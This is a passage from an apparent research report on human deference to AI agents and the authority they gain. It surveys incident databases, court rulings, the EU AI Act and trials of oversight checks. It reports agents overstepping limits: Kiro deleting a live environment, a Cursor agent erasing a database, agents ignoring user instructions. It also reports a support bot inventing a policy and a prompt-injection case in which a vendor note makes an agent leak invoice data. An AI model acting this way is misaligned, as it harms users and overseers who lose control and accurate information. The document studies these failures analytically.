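At the telecommunications company, the technologists who had sponsored the model got the result they wanted. The sales department came to rely on its predictions, and the salespeople's personal knowledge of customers counted for less. In the Dutch police, the intelligence officers who interpreted the algorithm's output gained most. They moved from a back office to a regular place in management meetings, and the algorithm kept its good reputation even after they had stopped relying on it. The lung specialists regularly considered their tool's output but still made the decisions themselves, and they became more confident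 in their own diagnoses.

A system's reputation can therefore be a poor guide to its authority. Disagreements between the system and the person presenting its output are a better guide. If decisions follow the person, that person has de facto authority, even if everyone else credits the system. The intelligence officers won such disagreements without the managers knowing about them.

Agents could make interpreters less important. The intelligence officers became influential because the map didn't show the reasons for its predictions and the managers wouldn't open the system. An agent can answer a manager's questions directly in plain language, so the manager may see no need for an interpreter. Without interpreters, there would be no chance for them to substitute their own judgment unnoticed, but a check would also be lost. The officers compared the predictions with police records before passing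 them on, and a clear explanation from an agent doesn't replace that comparison.

Sponsors might gain more broadly. In a 2025 paper on "gradual disempowerment", Jan Kulveit and five coauthors argue that institutions that delegate more work to AI will depend less on people, who could then lose income and bargaining power. EconoTimes stresses that the paper presents a scenario, with no probability or timetable. The sales department is at most a small example of part of that scenario. The salespeople lost standing because the company stopped treating their knowledge as what mattered, and the study doesn't show whether they also lost income.

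An organization that uses an agent can investigate who holds the authority fairly easily. It can keep the agent's original output, compare it with what the presenter passed on, and see which of the two the final decision followed. The police managers couldn't make this comparison, because by the end the officers were showing them one slide of advice with no source on it.

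## Incident reports

Incident reports begin with something that went wrong, and often with a journalist who heard about it, whereas field researchers observe whatever happens in the workplace they have chosen. The reports cover agents that act by themselves, which the field studies of older systems could not.

### Sorting 695 incidents

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, drew on two public databases, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository, which together held 3,754 records in June 2026. They searched for the names of agent products, the databases' own "agentic" tag, and titles containing "agent" or "bot". They then checked 950 candidates against the original news reports, keeping 695 incidents and excluding 255, about half of them because the system was not an agent.

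Two of the researchers described what had broken down in 200 of the incidents, grouped similar descriptions, and revised the groups over more than 16 rounds with the rest of the team. They ended up with 12 failure modes. To test how reliably people could apply these, the two researchers separately coded 139 incidents and calculated Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

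A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The values ranged from 0.74 to 0.93 across the modes, which is good agreement, though less reliable for the rare ones. Overextension of delegated authority, for example, applies to 6 percent of incidents, so two coders who assigned it at random at that rate would still agree 88 percent of the time. If its kappa were at the bottom of the range, the coders would have disagreed on about four of the 139 incidents, and only about nine would involve this mode, so its total could easily be several too high or too low.

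Three of the modes directly concern authority. In the table, low autonomy means the user took part at each step, and high autonomy means the agent led while the user delegated, approved or observed.

| Failure mode | All incidents (695) | Low autonomy (453) | High autonomy (242) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear agent role | 88 | 63 | 25 |
| Boundary violation | 261 | 170 | 91 |
| Overextension of delegated authority | 44 | 16 | 28 |

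An agent's role is unclear when people don't know they are dealing with an AI or whose authority it represents. A boundary violation means the agent did more than the user understood they had delegated. One journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31. Overextension means a permission given for one purpose carries over to others, like the write access left from the weekend migration in the earlier example.

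One incident can involve several modes, so the three counts can't be added up. None of the 12 modes exactly matches deference. The closest are errors that nobody noticed in time (152 incidents) and users' growing dependence on a system's support or judgment (54). Most of the incidents in the second group involve people who became emotionally attached to chatbots. Wang and colleagues also define agents broadly, and their low-autonomy incidents include an Alexa speaker that played loud music at 2 a.m.

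### Why the counts are not rates

Boundary violations outnumber overextensions by six to one in this collection, but they may not be more common in practice. Wang and colleagues draw no conclusions from the size of their counts. Calculating a rate would require a denominator that nobody has, such as the number of tasks agents carried out over the same period.

The counts also depend on how easily each kind of failure becomes public. The real reporting rates are unknown, but suppose, with invented rates, that the databases include one in 1,000 boundary violations, because users notice things like an unwanted delivery of eggs, but only one in 100,000 overextensions, because a leftover permission rarely leaves a visible trace. The 261 recorded boundary violations would then represent 261,000, and the 44 overextensions would represent 4.4 million.

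The collection is incomplete even as a record of public incidents. Wang and colleagues checked a random sample of 280 records that their search had passed over and found 23 that belonged in the study. At that rate, about 230 are missing, or a quarter of the total. Some incidents may also appear twice. A fifth of those with "agent" in the title were in both databases, whereas duplicates made up about 3 percent of all candidates. The difference might be because both databases cover agents more closely than older products, or because the researchers missed some duplicates.

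Overextension makes up 12 percent of the high-autonomy incidents and 4 percent of the low-autonomy ones. This is consistent with more independent agents extending their permissions further. But most of the high-autonomy incidents are recent, so the difference could also come from newer products or from what journalists now look for.

### An agent with an engineer's permissions

In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, let the company's coding agent, Kiro, make changes to a live system. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", which interrupted a service for 13 hours. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* attributes this account to the *Financial Times*, which cited four people familiar with the matter. The interruption affected AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their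 cloud spending, in one region in mainland China.

According to the *Financial Times*, AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the person operating them and gave them the same permissions. A change like this normally needs a second person's approval, but the engineers involved didn't need it. By the newspaper's account, then, the two-person rule didn't apply to the permissions Kiro was using. Wang and colleagues write that Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access and so "bypassed" the rule, which makes it sound as if the agent found a way around it.

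Amazon published a rebuttal blaming user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and not AI. It said the same misconfigured role could have caused the problem with any developer tool or a manual change. It called the event extremely limited and said it had received no customer inquiries about it. Amazon also told the *Financial Times* that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro asks for authorization before acting unless users change the default. Amazon called the newspaper's report of a second AWS outage involving an AI tool "entirely false". A spokesperson told GeekWire that the second event took place elsewhere in Amazon.

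Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have deleted the environment alone, because the misconfiguration meant that the change needed one person's agreement instead of two. But an engineer working alone would have decided to delete it. A senior AWS employee told the *Financial Times* that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention". If that describes this case, perhaps no person decided to delete the environment. Wang and colleagues similarly argue that one person satisfied a control meant to require two, and that this person was no longer making the decision.

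The engineer deferred to Kiro in one of two ways, and the published accounts don't show which. The engineer may have approved Kiro's request to delete the environment, perhaps without reading it closely. Or the engineer may have let Kiro act without asking for approval, authorizing it to fix a problem and leaving the method open. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production (live) systems. The Decoder sees a tension between this change and blaming user error, but a company that sincerely blamed a misconfigured role would also tighten access.

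The public records of the case differ on whether Kiro's changes were authorized. OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026), whose summary is labeled "AI generated", describes them as "unauthorized", although the *Financial Times* reported that engineers had allowed the agent to make changes. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026) lists five reports. Three are news articles that rely on the *Financial Times*, one is a blog post and one is Amazon's rebuttal, so they provide much less independent evidence than five separate accounts would. An automated classification on the same page gives AI as the main cause, which Amazon disputes.

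### A policy that only the support agent knew about

In April 2025, the coding tool Cursor began logging customers out when they switched between devices. Customers who emailed support got a reply from "Sam", an AI system, which said the logouts were "expected behavior" under a new login policy that did not exist. According to eWeek, the email described "one device per subscription as a core security feature".

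The story spread among developers, and some customers reportedly canceled their subscriptions (Goldman, 2025, *A customer support AI went rogue*). Michael Truell, a cofounder of Cursor's developer, Anysphere, then apologized on Reddit for "an incorrect response from a front-line AI support bot". He added that Anysphere had recently changed how it secured sessions and was investigating whether that had caused the logouts (quoted at more length in Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*).

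In this case, customers deferred to Sam, and they had good reason to. People often learn a company's policy from a support email, and this one explained something that was really happening to them. As far as the reports show, Sam needed very little access beyond the ability to send email as Cursor's support team. Anysphere had authorized it to answer customers but presumably not to make policy. For customers, though, Sam's answer was in effect the policy until Truell contradicted it.

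Wang and colleagues cite this case as an example of an unclear agent role. If Sam had signed its emails as an AI, some customers might have looked for confirmation, though a disclaimer didn't help at Meta. Even then, customers could not easily have checked the claim, because only Anysphere employees knew the real policy.

Goldman's article treats Sam as a chatbot, like the Air Canada one that invented a refund policy, and distinguishes both from autonomous agents that complete tasks. Wang and colleagues classify Sam as a high-autonomy case because they sort cases by the role people played at the moment of failure, and nobody at Anysphere seems to have been involved in the reply. The AI Incident Database's *Cursor AI support bot ("Sam")* dates the incident to April 19, the day Goldman's article appeared, although the events began earlier that week.

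### Advice from an outdated wiki

Amazon described a simpler case of deference to an AI tool in March 2026, after a series of outages on its retail website and app. It said that in one outage an engineer followed "inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki", and that none of the outages involved AI-written code.

On this account, the tool only gave advice, and nobody has reported that it went beyond its role, which was presumably to answer questions. An engineer reading the old wiki directly could also have been misled, but might have noticed the date on the page or a reference to a system that no longer existed, clues that a short answer from an AI tool can leave out.

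Amazon maintains that the cause was "unrelated to AI" and that its systems let a user error have a broader impact than it should have. An error can both start with bad advice and spread because of weak safeguards, as apparently happened at Meta in the same month.

The public learned about the engineer almost by accident, when Amazon disclosed the wiki error while disputing press coverage. According to Fortune (2026), CNBC and the *Financial Times* had seen internal documents that originally cited "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", but someone deleted the reference before the meeting about the incidents. The kind of system involved is also uncertain. An earlier article in Fortune (2026) quotes Amazon's post as blaming advice from "an agent", but the version on Amazon's website has "an AI tool".

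ProPublica reported in June 2025 that an AI tool had flagged US Department of Veterans Affairs contracts for cancellation. A flag didn't itself cancel a contract, so the tool's authority depended on whether staff judged each contract for themselves or canceled it because of the flag. The number of flagged contracts doesn't show which they did.

### Approvals behind damaged files

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files, including what users had approved before things went wrong. ("YOLO mode" is a nickname for letting an agent act without asking.) Users posted most of the reports on GitHub. Only 158 describe confirmed harm. Another 49 demonstrate a possible attack, and 83 describe a flaw that nobody had shown to cause damage.

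Users' review of the agent's requests was a factor in 105 of the reports. In 80, the user had allowed the agent to act without asking for approval, and in 31 the approval prompt contained too little information for the user to judge the request. Six reports involved both.

Automatic approval probably causes some damage, but it may be hardly more common in these reports than in ordinary use. It appears in 80 of the 290 reports, or 28 percent, and Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission prompts switched off. The comparison is very rough, because the reports cover 13 products and many describe flaws instead of accidents. If all 80 came from the 158 cases of confirmed harm, the share would be 51 percent, which would suggest a much stronger link between automatic approval and damage.

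The 31 uninformative prompts are a different problem, because even a conscientious user could have approved them. A request to run a script called setup.py looks routine but doesn't show what the script contains. When a user asked OpenAI's Codex to replace one word in a file, Codex asked permission to run a dense line of code that few people would read. The user could also choose not to see that kind of request again. Like Aghion and Tirole's uninformed boss, someone who approves such a command formally authorizes it without knowing what it will change, but here paying more attention wouldn't help much.

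Users had also set limits that failed. In 38 reports the agent ignored an instruction, and in 28 the instruction had dropped out of the agent's working memory when its software condensed a long session. An instruction such as "don't read my passwords" restricts what the agent is allowed to do but doesn't remove its access, so it can still read the passwords if it loses or ignores the instruction. One Cursor user instead expanded what the agent could do by switching off delete protection so that it could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90 percent of the project.

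Sometimes nobody knows how much access an agent has. Wang and colleagues describe a Cursor agent doing a routine task for a company called PocketOS. The agent used a digital key issued for managing web domains, but the key also allowed it to delete live data. In about nine seconds, it erased the company's main database and the backups stored with it.

### Deference that nobody reports

All of these cases became public because something visibly went wrong. Suppose employees act on an agent's answers 10,000 times without checking them. If the agent is wrong 2 percent of the time, one wrong answer in 20 causes visible harm, and one harmful case in ten reaches the press, there would be one public incident report. The other 9,999 answers would include 9,800 correct ones, 190 wrong ones that did no visible harm, and nine harmful ones that stayed inside the company.

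The number of incident reports doesn't show whether people trust a good agent too readily or simply have a bad one. If employees at one company defer to their agent half as often as employees at another, but their agent is wrong twice as often, both companies would produce the same number of reports. The reports also leave out people who caught a mistake. Ten other engineers at Amazon may have received the same advice from the outdated wiki and rejected it, and nobody would have written an article about them.

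Zhong and colleagues recorded when users became aware of harm, where the reports made this clear. Users noticed at once in 83 percent of these cases and later in 10 percent. In 8 percent, they had not noticed, and a security researcher reported the problem. The last figure is almost certainly too low, because people who never discover a leak don't report one. Harm from deference can be even harder to see. For example, if an agent wrongly rejects a good job applicant, the manager who picks from its shortlist never learns of the mistake.

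Better records would help with the cases that do surface. Wang and colleagues note that neither database records how independently the agent was running, whether there was an approval checkpoint, or how many actions the agent took between the last human input and the harm. To help answer questions about authority, the databases would also need to record who had authorized the agent and what it was authorized to do. Even complete records of failures would not show how often people defer to agents or how often deferring works well. To learn that, an organization would have to examine a random sample of ordinary decisions, including those nobody complained about.

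## Court rulings and statutes

Judges usually have to settle who made a decision in order to rule on a case, while an incident database can leave that open. European judges have had to address the question directly because of Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them about as seriously. Exceptions apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorized by a law that includes safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent.

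A company might try to avoid Article 22 by putting a person between the software and the outcome. Courts have therefore had to determine whether that person actually decides anything, which is close to asking who has de facto authority. The best-known cases involve a credit score, fraud-detection software and a website chatbot. None of these is an AI agent, but much of the reasoning also applies to agents.

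### A score that decides for the bank

In July 2018, a woman whom the court papers call OQ applied to a German bank, TeamBank, for a loan of 5,000 euros. The credit agency SCHUFA sent the bank a score of 85.96 percent, which TeamBank classed as "significantly increased to high risk". PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* reports that the bank refused the loan, although SCHUFA had no record of payment problems. When OQ asked for an explanation, SCHUFA described its methods in broad terms but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

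In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. The score also had to affect people significantly. The German court that referred the case had found that it did, because banks almost always refused consumer loans to people with low scores.

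The CJEU also wanted to prevent a gap in legal protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA wouldn't have to give OQ an explanation because it had decided nothing, and the bank couldn't give one because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. Under the ruling, scoring of this kind is unlawful unless one of the exceptions applies.

According to PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions*, the German court observed that a low score almost always led to a refusal, even when the loan otherwise looked worthwhile. The refusals of otherwise worthwhile loans are the more telling evidence that banks relied on the scores. Refusals that follow low scores don't prove this on their own, since a loan officer who read every file might have turned down the same people.

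The CJEU left national courts to judge how much a score mattered in each case, and German courts soon disagreed about who must prove this. LG Bayreuth's *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), a regional court's judgment, presumes that a company that pays for scores relies on them, unless SCHUFA shows otherwise. Higher courts in Munich and Nuremberg required specific proof that the score had determined the decision about the claimant, and dismissed claims without it.

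Suppose 100 people with low scores apply to a bank, and it refuses 98 of them. If it would have refused 60 of those anyway because they earned too little, the score changed the outcome for only 38, yet it clearly has a determining role at this bank. Bayreuth's presumption would help all 98, while a strict rule would help only those of the 38 who can prove what happened inside the bank, which is probably very few.

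OQ won her own case in November 2025. TeamBank told the regulator that it requested a SCHUFA score for every application, but the score was one factor among several, such as income. The court in Wiesbaden still found the bank's reliance on the score sufficient, PPC Land reports. SCHUFA had built a special version of the score for this bank's loans, and the court reasoned that a customized score would carry substantial weight.

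In October 2026, Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled on when people can demand an explanation of their SCHUFA credit score. Nicolas (2026) reports in *SCHUFA-Urteil* that they can demand details of the calculation if a company's decision depended substantially on the score. The court set aside the judgments in four cases and sent them back to Dresden, according to n-tv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026). It also specified what people must state to get an explanation (Schebitz, *SCHUFA-Auskunft*, 2026). Hubrig (2026) warns in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* ("Transparency only once it hurts") that the rulings set a dangerous course but drew little attention because SCHUFA is already replacing the scoring model they concern.

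The CJEU's reasoning fits the earlier example of an agent that cuts 200 job applications to five. If nobody looks at the other 195 applications, the agent's ranking is probably the decision for those applicants. Article 22 protects only people, so a company whose invoice an agent wrongly rejects would have to rely on its contract.

### Uber's human reviewers

Uber closed four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud and said its own staff had made the decisions. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, software flagged suspicious activity using dozens of rules, and two members of a risk team then made the final decision. Uber's internal rules required them to consider facts beyond what the software provided. Both had to agree before Uber closed an account, and the Amsterdam District Court accepted Uber's description of this process as showing meaningful human involvement, according to De Clercq's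 *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*.

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed that finding for three of the four drivers. The court held that Uber had not shown its reviews were "much more than a purely symbolic act", in the translation by Fountain Court Chambers (2023), whose member Jacob Turner advised the drivers' lawyer. Uber had not explained how the reviewers influenced these decisions, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the three drivers. The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed that driver before closing the account, which made real human involvement plausible.

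The court found that Uber hadn't shown that its reviewers did more than approve whatever the software flagged. It did not find that they had done only that. This is nearly the opposite of the approach in Munich and Nuremberg, and it seems fairer, because a driver can't know what happened in the risk team's office. An organization with AI agents should therefore expect that requiring two people to agree will count for little without a record of what they looked at.

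Interviewing a driver is useful evidence that a reviewer paid attention, but the reviewer could still do what the software suggested. The number of flagged drivers whom reviewers cleared would be better evidence of independent judgment, particularly if someone checked whether those drivers were innocent. WageIndicator's *April 2023* (2023) notes that the court had no figures or examples showing that the risk team had contacted drivers after a temporary block and decided their cases based on those conversations.

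In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber 824,990,000 euros over its automated blocking of drivers. According to *Automated decisions* (2026) by CNIL, the French regulator that worked on the case, Uber's systems temporarily blocked drivers suspected of fraud, and blocked drivers with low ratings temporarily or permanently, with no human involvement. The blocking took place from 2018 to 2022, and Uber has since stopped it (PPC Land, *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*). Uber has appealed, calling the fine disproportionate and saying that its policies include human reviews (Sterling, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*).

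Under the 2023 ruling, hiring somebody just to click "confirm" is a poor defense for a company. The authority's draft guidance of March 2025 also weakens that defense, since it would require reviewers to have real power to overrule the software and to use it when warranted. The law may loosen, though. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed turning Article 22 from an individual right into a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed.

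Another lawsuit concerns smaller decisions. WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, a summary of a class action, argues that Uber also violates Article 22 by automatically choosing which driver gets a ride and for how much. A single ride offer is the kind of decision Barnard thought people accept without question. But a preliminary report the foundation commissioned estimates that 48 percent of drivers in a Dutch dataset ended up earning less per hour, losing an average of 7,508 euros a year. The summary gives only the claimants' side.

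### An airline and its chatbot

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travelers. The chatbot answered that customers who had already traveled could apply for the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that contradicted this. Moffatt bought two tickets, applied for the discount within days and spent months asking for it. Air Canada didn't pay, although one of its representatives admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

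In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". He reasoned that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

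Rivers found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation. The airline owed Moffatt a duty of care but carelessly gave misleading information, and Moffatt lost money by reasonably relying on it. Moffatt had no reason to think one part of the website was less reliable than another, and didn't have to check them against each other. Air Canada had to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

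Rivers did not address whether the chatbot was authorized to announce a refund policy, because he treated its words as the airline's own. By the same reasoning, Anysphere would probably be responsible for the login policy that its support bot, Sam, invented for Cursor, although customers would still have to prove a loss.

*Moffatt* is famous but carries little weight as precedent. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, calls it a low-level decision that analyzes the problem rather superficially. Air Canada also defended itself badly, giving no information about how the chatbot worked and relying on contract terms without producing them. Barry Sookman, in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), sees the case as a small step beyond earlier cases on companies' liability for pre-programmed tools.

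### Authority from appearances and acceptance

In agency law, an "agent" is a person who acts for another, the principal. The principal is bound by what the agent does with actual authority, which corresponds roughly to a mandate. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law, describes two ways in which an agent's acts beyond that authority can also bind the principal.

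Apparent authority exists when an outsider reasonably believes that someone has authority to act for the principal, and the belief is traceable to something the principal said or did. If a company makes an employee "head of purchasing" but privately forbids orders above $5,000, a supplier who doesn't know about the limit and accepts a normal order for $20,000 can hold the company to it. The employee's own assurances of authority would not be enough to bind the company.

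The other is ratification, which means accepting an unauthorized act afterward so that it counts as authorized from the start. Suppose the invoice agent, which has no mandate to buy anything, orders 40 office chairs. If a human employee had done this, and a manager with the power to buy furniture found out and put the chairs to use, the company would have to pay for them. Silence can also count as ratification when someone who objected would be expected to say so. But the person accepting the act generally has to know the important facts and be entitled to approve it, so a receptionist with no power to buy furniture wouldn't ratify the order by unpacking the chairs.

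Ratification is therefore stricter than the way agents gain authority in many offices. Colleagues who get used to an agent's address corrections can give it de facto authority without knowing that its permission covered only a migration. In law, their habit would not normally count as the company's approval. It might still affect outsiders. If a company lets an agent issue refunds in its name for months, customers have good reason to believe that the next refund is valid too.

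Neither doctrine strictly applies to software. The *Restatement* says in a comment that a computer program can't legally be an agent because it isn't a person, and treats programs as instruments of whoever uses them. If a program malfunctions in a way nobody foresaw, its user is in the same position as the owner of any other faulty tool. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (1999), which nearly all US states have adopted, likewise allows "electronic agents" to form contracts even if no person knew about or reviewed their actions.

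Samir Chopra and Laurence White, in *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011), argue that courts could apply agency law to software without first making it a legal person. They point out that enslaved people in ancient Rome could make contracts that bound their owners, although Roman law denied them legal personality. Agency law has the advantage of limiting which of an agent's deals its user has to honor. If a customer talks a car dealer's agent into selling a new car for one dollar, the customer can't reasonably believe that the dealer authorized the sale. Ordinary contract law can often lead to the same result, since people generally can't enforce an offer they knew was a mistake.

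The main difficulty arises when the company isn't bound. A human agent who falsely claims authority can be personally liable to the outsider, but software has no money and nobody can sue it. Treating the software's statements as the company's own, as Rivers did, is simpler and safer for a customer who was reasonably misled.

Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used screening tools from the software company Workday, and was rejected every time. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge in California ruled in July 2024 that he could sue Workday for discrimination as the employers' agent. On the facts Mobley alleged, the software helped decide whom to reject and did more than apply the employers' criteria. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied, which made it plausible that no person had read the application. In May 2025, the judge allowed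 the age discrimination claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants over 40.

The agent in this case is Workday, a company that a court can order to pay, so the ruling doesn't settle whether software itself can have apparent authority. But it supports the earlier point that some of an AI system's authority belongs to whoever built or configured it. The court had not decided whether the tools discriminated.

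### What the EU's AI Act asks of overseers

The courts in these cases examined oversight after somebody complained. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act (2024) instead requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. High-risk uses include screening job applicants and judging whether people are creditworthy. An agent that matches invoices or edits code would usually fall outside this category, and the agent at Meta probably would too.

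The safeguards must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. The provider either builds them in or specifies what the organization using the system has to do. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversee the system must be able to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- remain aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a possible tendency to rely or over-rely on a system's output;
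- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

When a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other physical features, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Article 26 also requires organizations using high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

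Overseers can't rely on any of this yet, because an amendment postponed the high-risk rules, which were due to apply from August 2026. They will now apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that EU safety laws already regulate.

Article 14 is unusual in naming automation bias, but awareness is a modest goal. A reminder didn't prevent the bias among pilots in the flight simulator, and a course on AI didn't fully prevent it among the doctors who consulted GPT-4o. Article 14 also sets no minimum for how many errors an overseer must catch. A provider might satisfy the provision on bias with an on-screen warning, unless regulators interpret "effectively" more strictly.

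### Can an oversight rule make things worse?

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. Green argues from the evidence that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require. They often follow an algorithm's bad advice, and when they overrule it, they frequently make the decision worse.

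Green also argues that a rule nobody can follow may be worse than no rule, because it lets an agency adopt a faulty or controversial algorithm by promising that a person will catch its mistakes. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the official overseeing the algorithm, who had little chance of preventing it. In Suchman's terms, the rule gives the system moral legitimacy that its performance doesn't justify.

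Green proposes that before a government agency uses an algorithm, it should justify using one at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit the justification and evidence to public review. A private company would be unlikely to submit its invoice agent to public review, but requiring evidence beforehand would make sense there too.

Other scholars see more value in keeping a person in the loop. Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price point out in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that people are included for many reasons besides catching errors, such as treating those affected with dignity, slowing a process down or taking responsibility for it. The Uber driver who got an interview could at least answer the accusation, even if the interviewer was no better than the software at recognizing fraud. These benefits are a good reason to keep people involved, but they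 don't help an agency keep a promise of accuracy to the public.

Sarah Sterz and colleagues, in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), treat oversight as a design problem, arguing that overseers can be effective if they have enough power to change the outcome, suitable access to the relevant information, control over their own conduct, and the right intentions. On this view, Green's evidence shows that many overseers lack these conditions, but not that the conditions are impossible to provide. Measuring how often a particular check catches errors requires experiments.

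The Uber ruling suggests another reply, that a rule requiring human review also gives people something to enforce. Without Article 22, the drivers would have had a weaker case, and the court would have had less reason to examine what the risk team did. The court did not accept that Uber's reviewers made its decisions legitimate. But three drivers had to go through two courts to establish this, and most people who lose an account or a loan will never sue. For them, a symbolic review could still make the decision seem legitimate, as Green fears. Green's proposal would put the burden on the organization before anyone lost anything.

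## Trials of ways to check an agent's actions

Green wants agencies to show that human oversight works before they rely on it. For AI agents, the most direct test is to plant bad requests and count how many get through. Several groups ran such tests in 2026, but their results are hard to rank because they used different people and requests. A check also has to let good actions through, which not every trial measured.

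### One dangerous command in a long session

Anthropic published the largest of these trials in August 2026. The company paid 1,053 testers, hired through a research vendor, to do coding work in a test environment. During the work, each tester was asked to approve a clearly dangerous command, which would not have run even if approved. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused. Claude Code's automated check, called auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands (89 percent).

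Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5 percent of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The automated check did equally well throughout. The decline looks like a result of fatigue or habit, but Anthropic doesn't report whether it randomized when the dangerous command appeared. If it didn't, the testers who saw the command late may have been those who clicked through prompts fastest.

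Testers added almost nothing to the automated check. They refused only six of the 116 dangerous commands it allowed, so using both would have raised the share of such commands stopped from 89.0 to 89.6 percent.

Anthropic had an interest in this result because it was about to make auto mode the default for new sessions on several of its plans. Biased counting is unlikely to explain a gap this large, but the choice of commands could have favored the check, because software designed to block destructive commands should do well on clearly destructive ones. Anthropic also doesn't report how many safe commands the check blocked by mistake in this trial, and a check that blocked everything would have scored 100 percent. The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose.

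Anthropic's data from real use addresses that last problem but has others. Among sessions that the company's safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, and a model graded the harm. The comparison also depends on what gets flagged. If the safety systems flagged twice as many auto mode sessions, and the extra ones were all harmless, the share with serious harm would halve without preventing any harm.

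### What the prompt shows

Some bad requests look fine even to a reviewer who reads them closely. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The agent is allowed to send files and the auditor is an approved recipient, so the request is bad only because of what happened several steps earlier.

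Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and asked each to judge 12 requests, half of which were bad. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Bad requests approved | Good requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The action's exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
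| Those details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with a summary of the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

In the invoice example, reviewers read in the summary that the attachment "was built from raw invoice rows" and had to decide for themselves whether that broke the user's instructions. Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The further gain from summarizing it could be due to chance, and Hossain and colleagues did not preregister their analysis. When a violation depended on several steps, reviewers did no better with the summary than with the log, letting through 7 of 30 bad requests with each.

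Better prompts also take longer to review. At these speeds, the manager with 300 prompts before lunch would need about 80 minutes to review them as short descriptions and 165 minutes as summaries.

Even with the short description, these volunteers refused 45 percent of bad requests, more than three times the rate among Anthropic's testers. The tasks differed in many ways, but one likely reason is that the volunteers' only job was to review requests, and half of them were bad. Anthropic's testers saw a single bad request while trying to get something else done, which is closer to how people use agents. So all four prompts would probably do worse in an office than in this trial.

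Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three user studies on how people verify the work of an agent that operates a computer. Hossain and colleagues report that one of the displays tested helped people find errors faster but also raised their false confidence.

Another approach is to change how often the agent asks for confirmation. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) describes an experiment in which 48 people supervised long tasks. Confirming the agent's work at intermediate points, instead of only at the end, cut the time to finish by 13.5 percent, and 81 percent of participants preferred it. These figures don't show whether the intermediate checks helped people catch dangerous actions.

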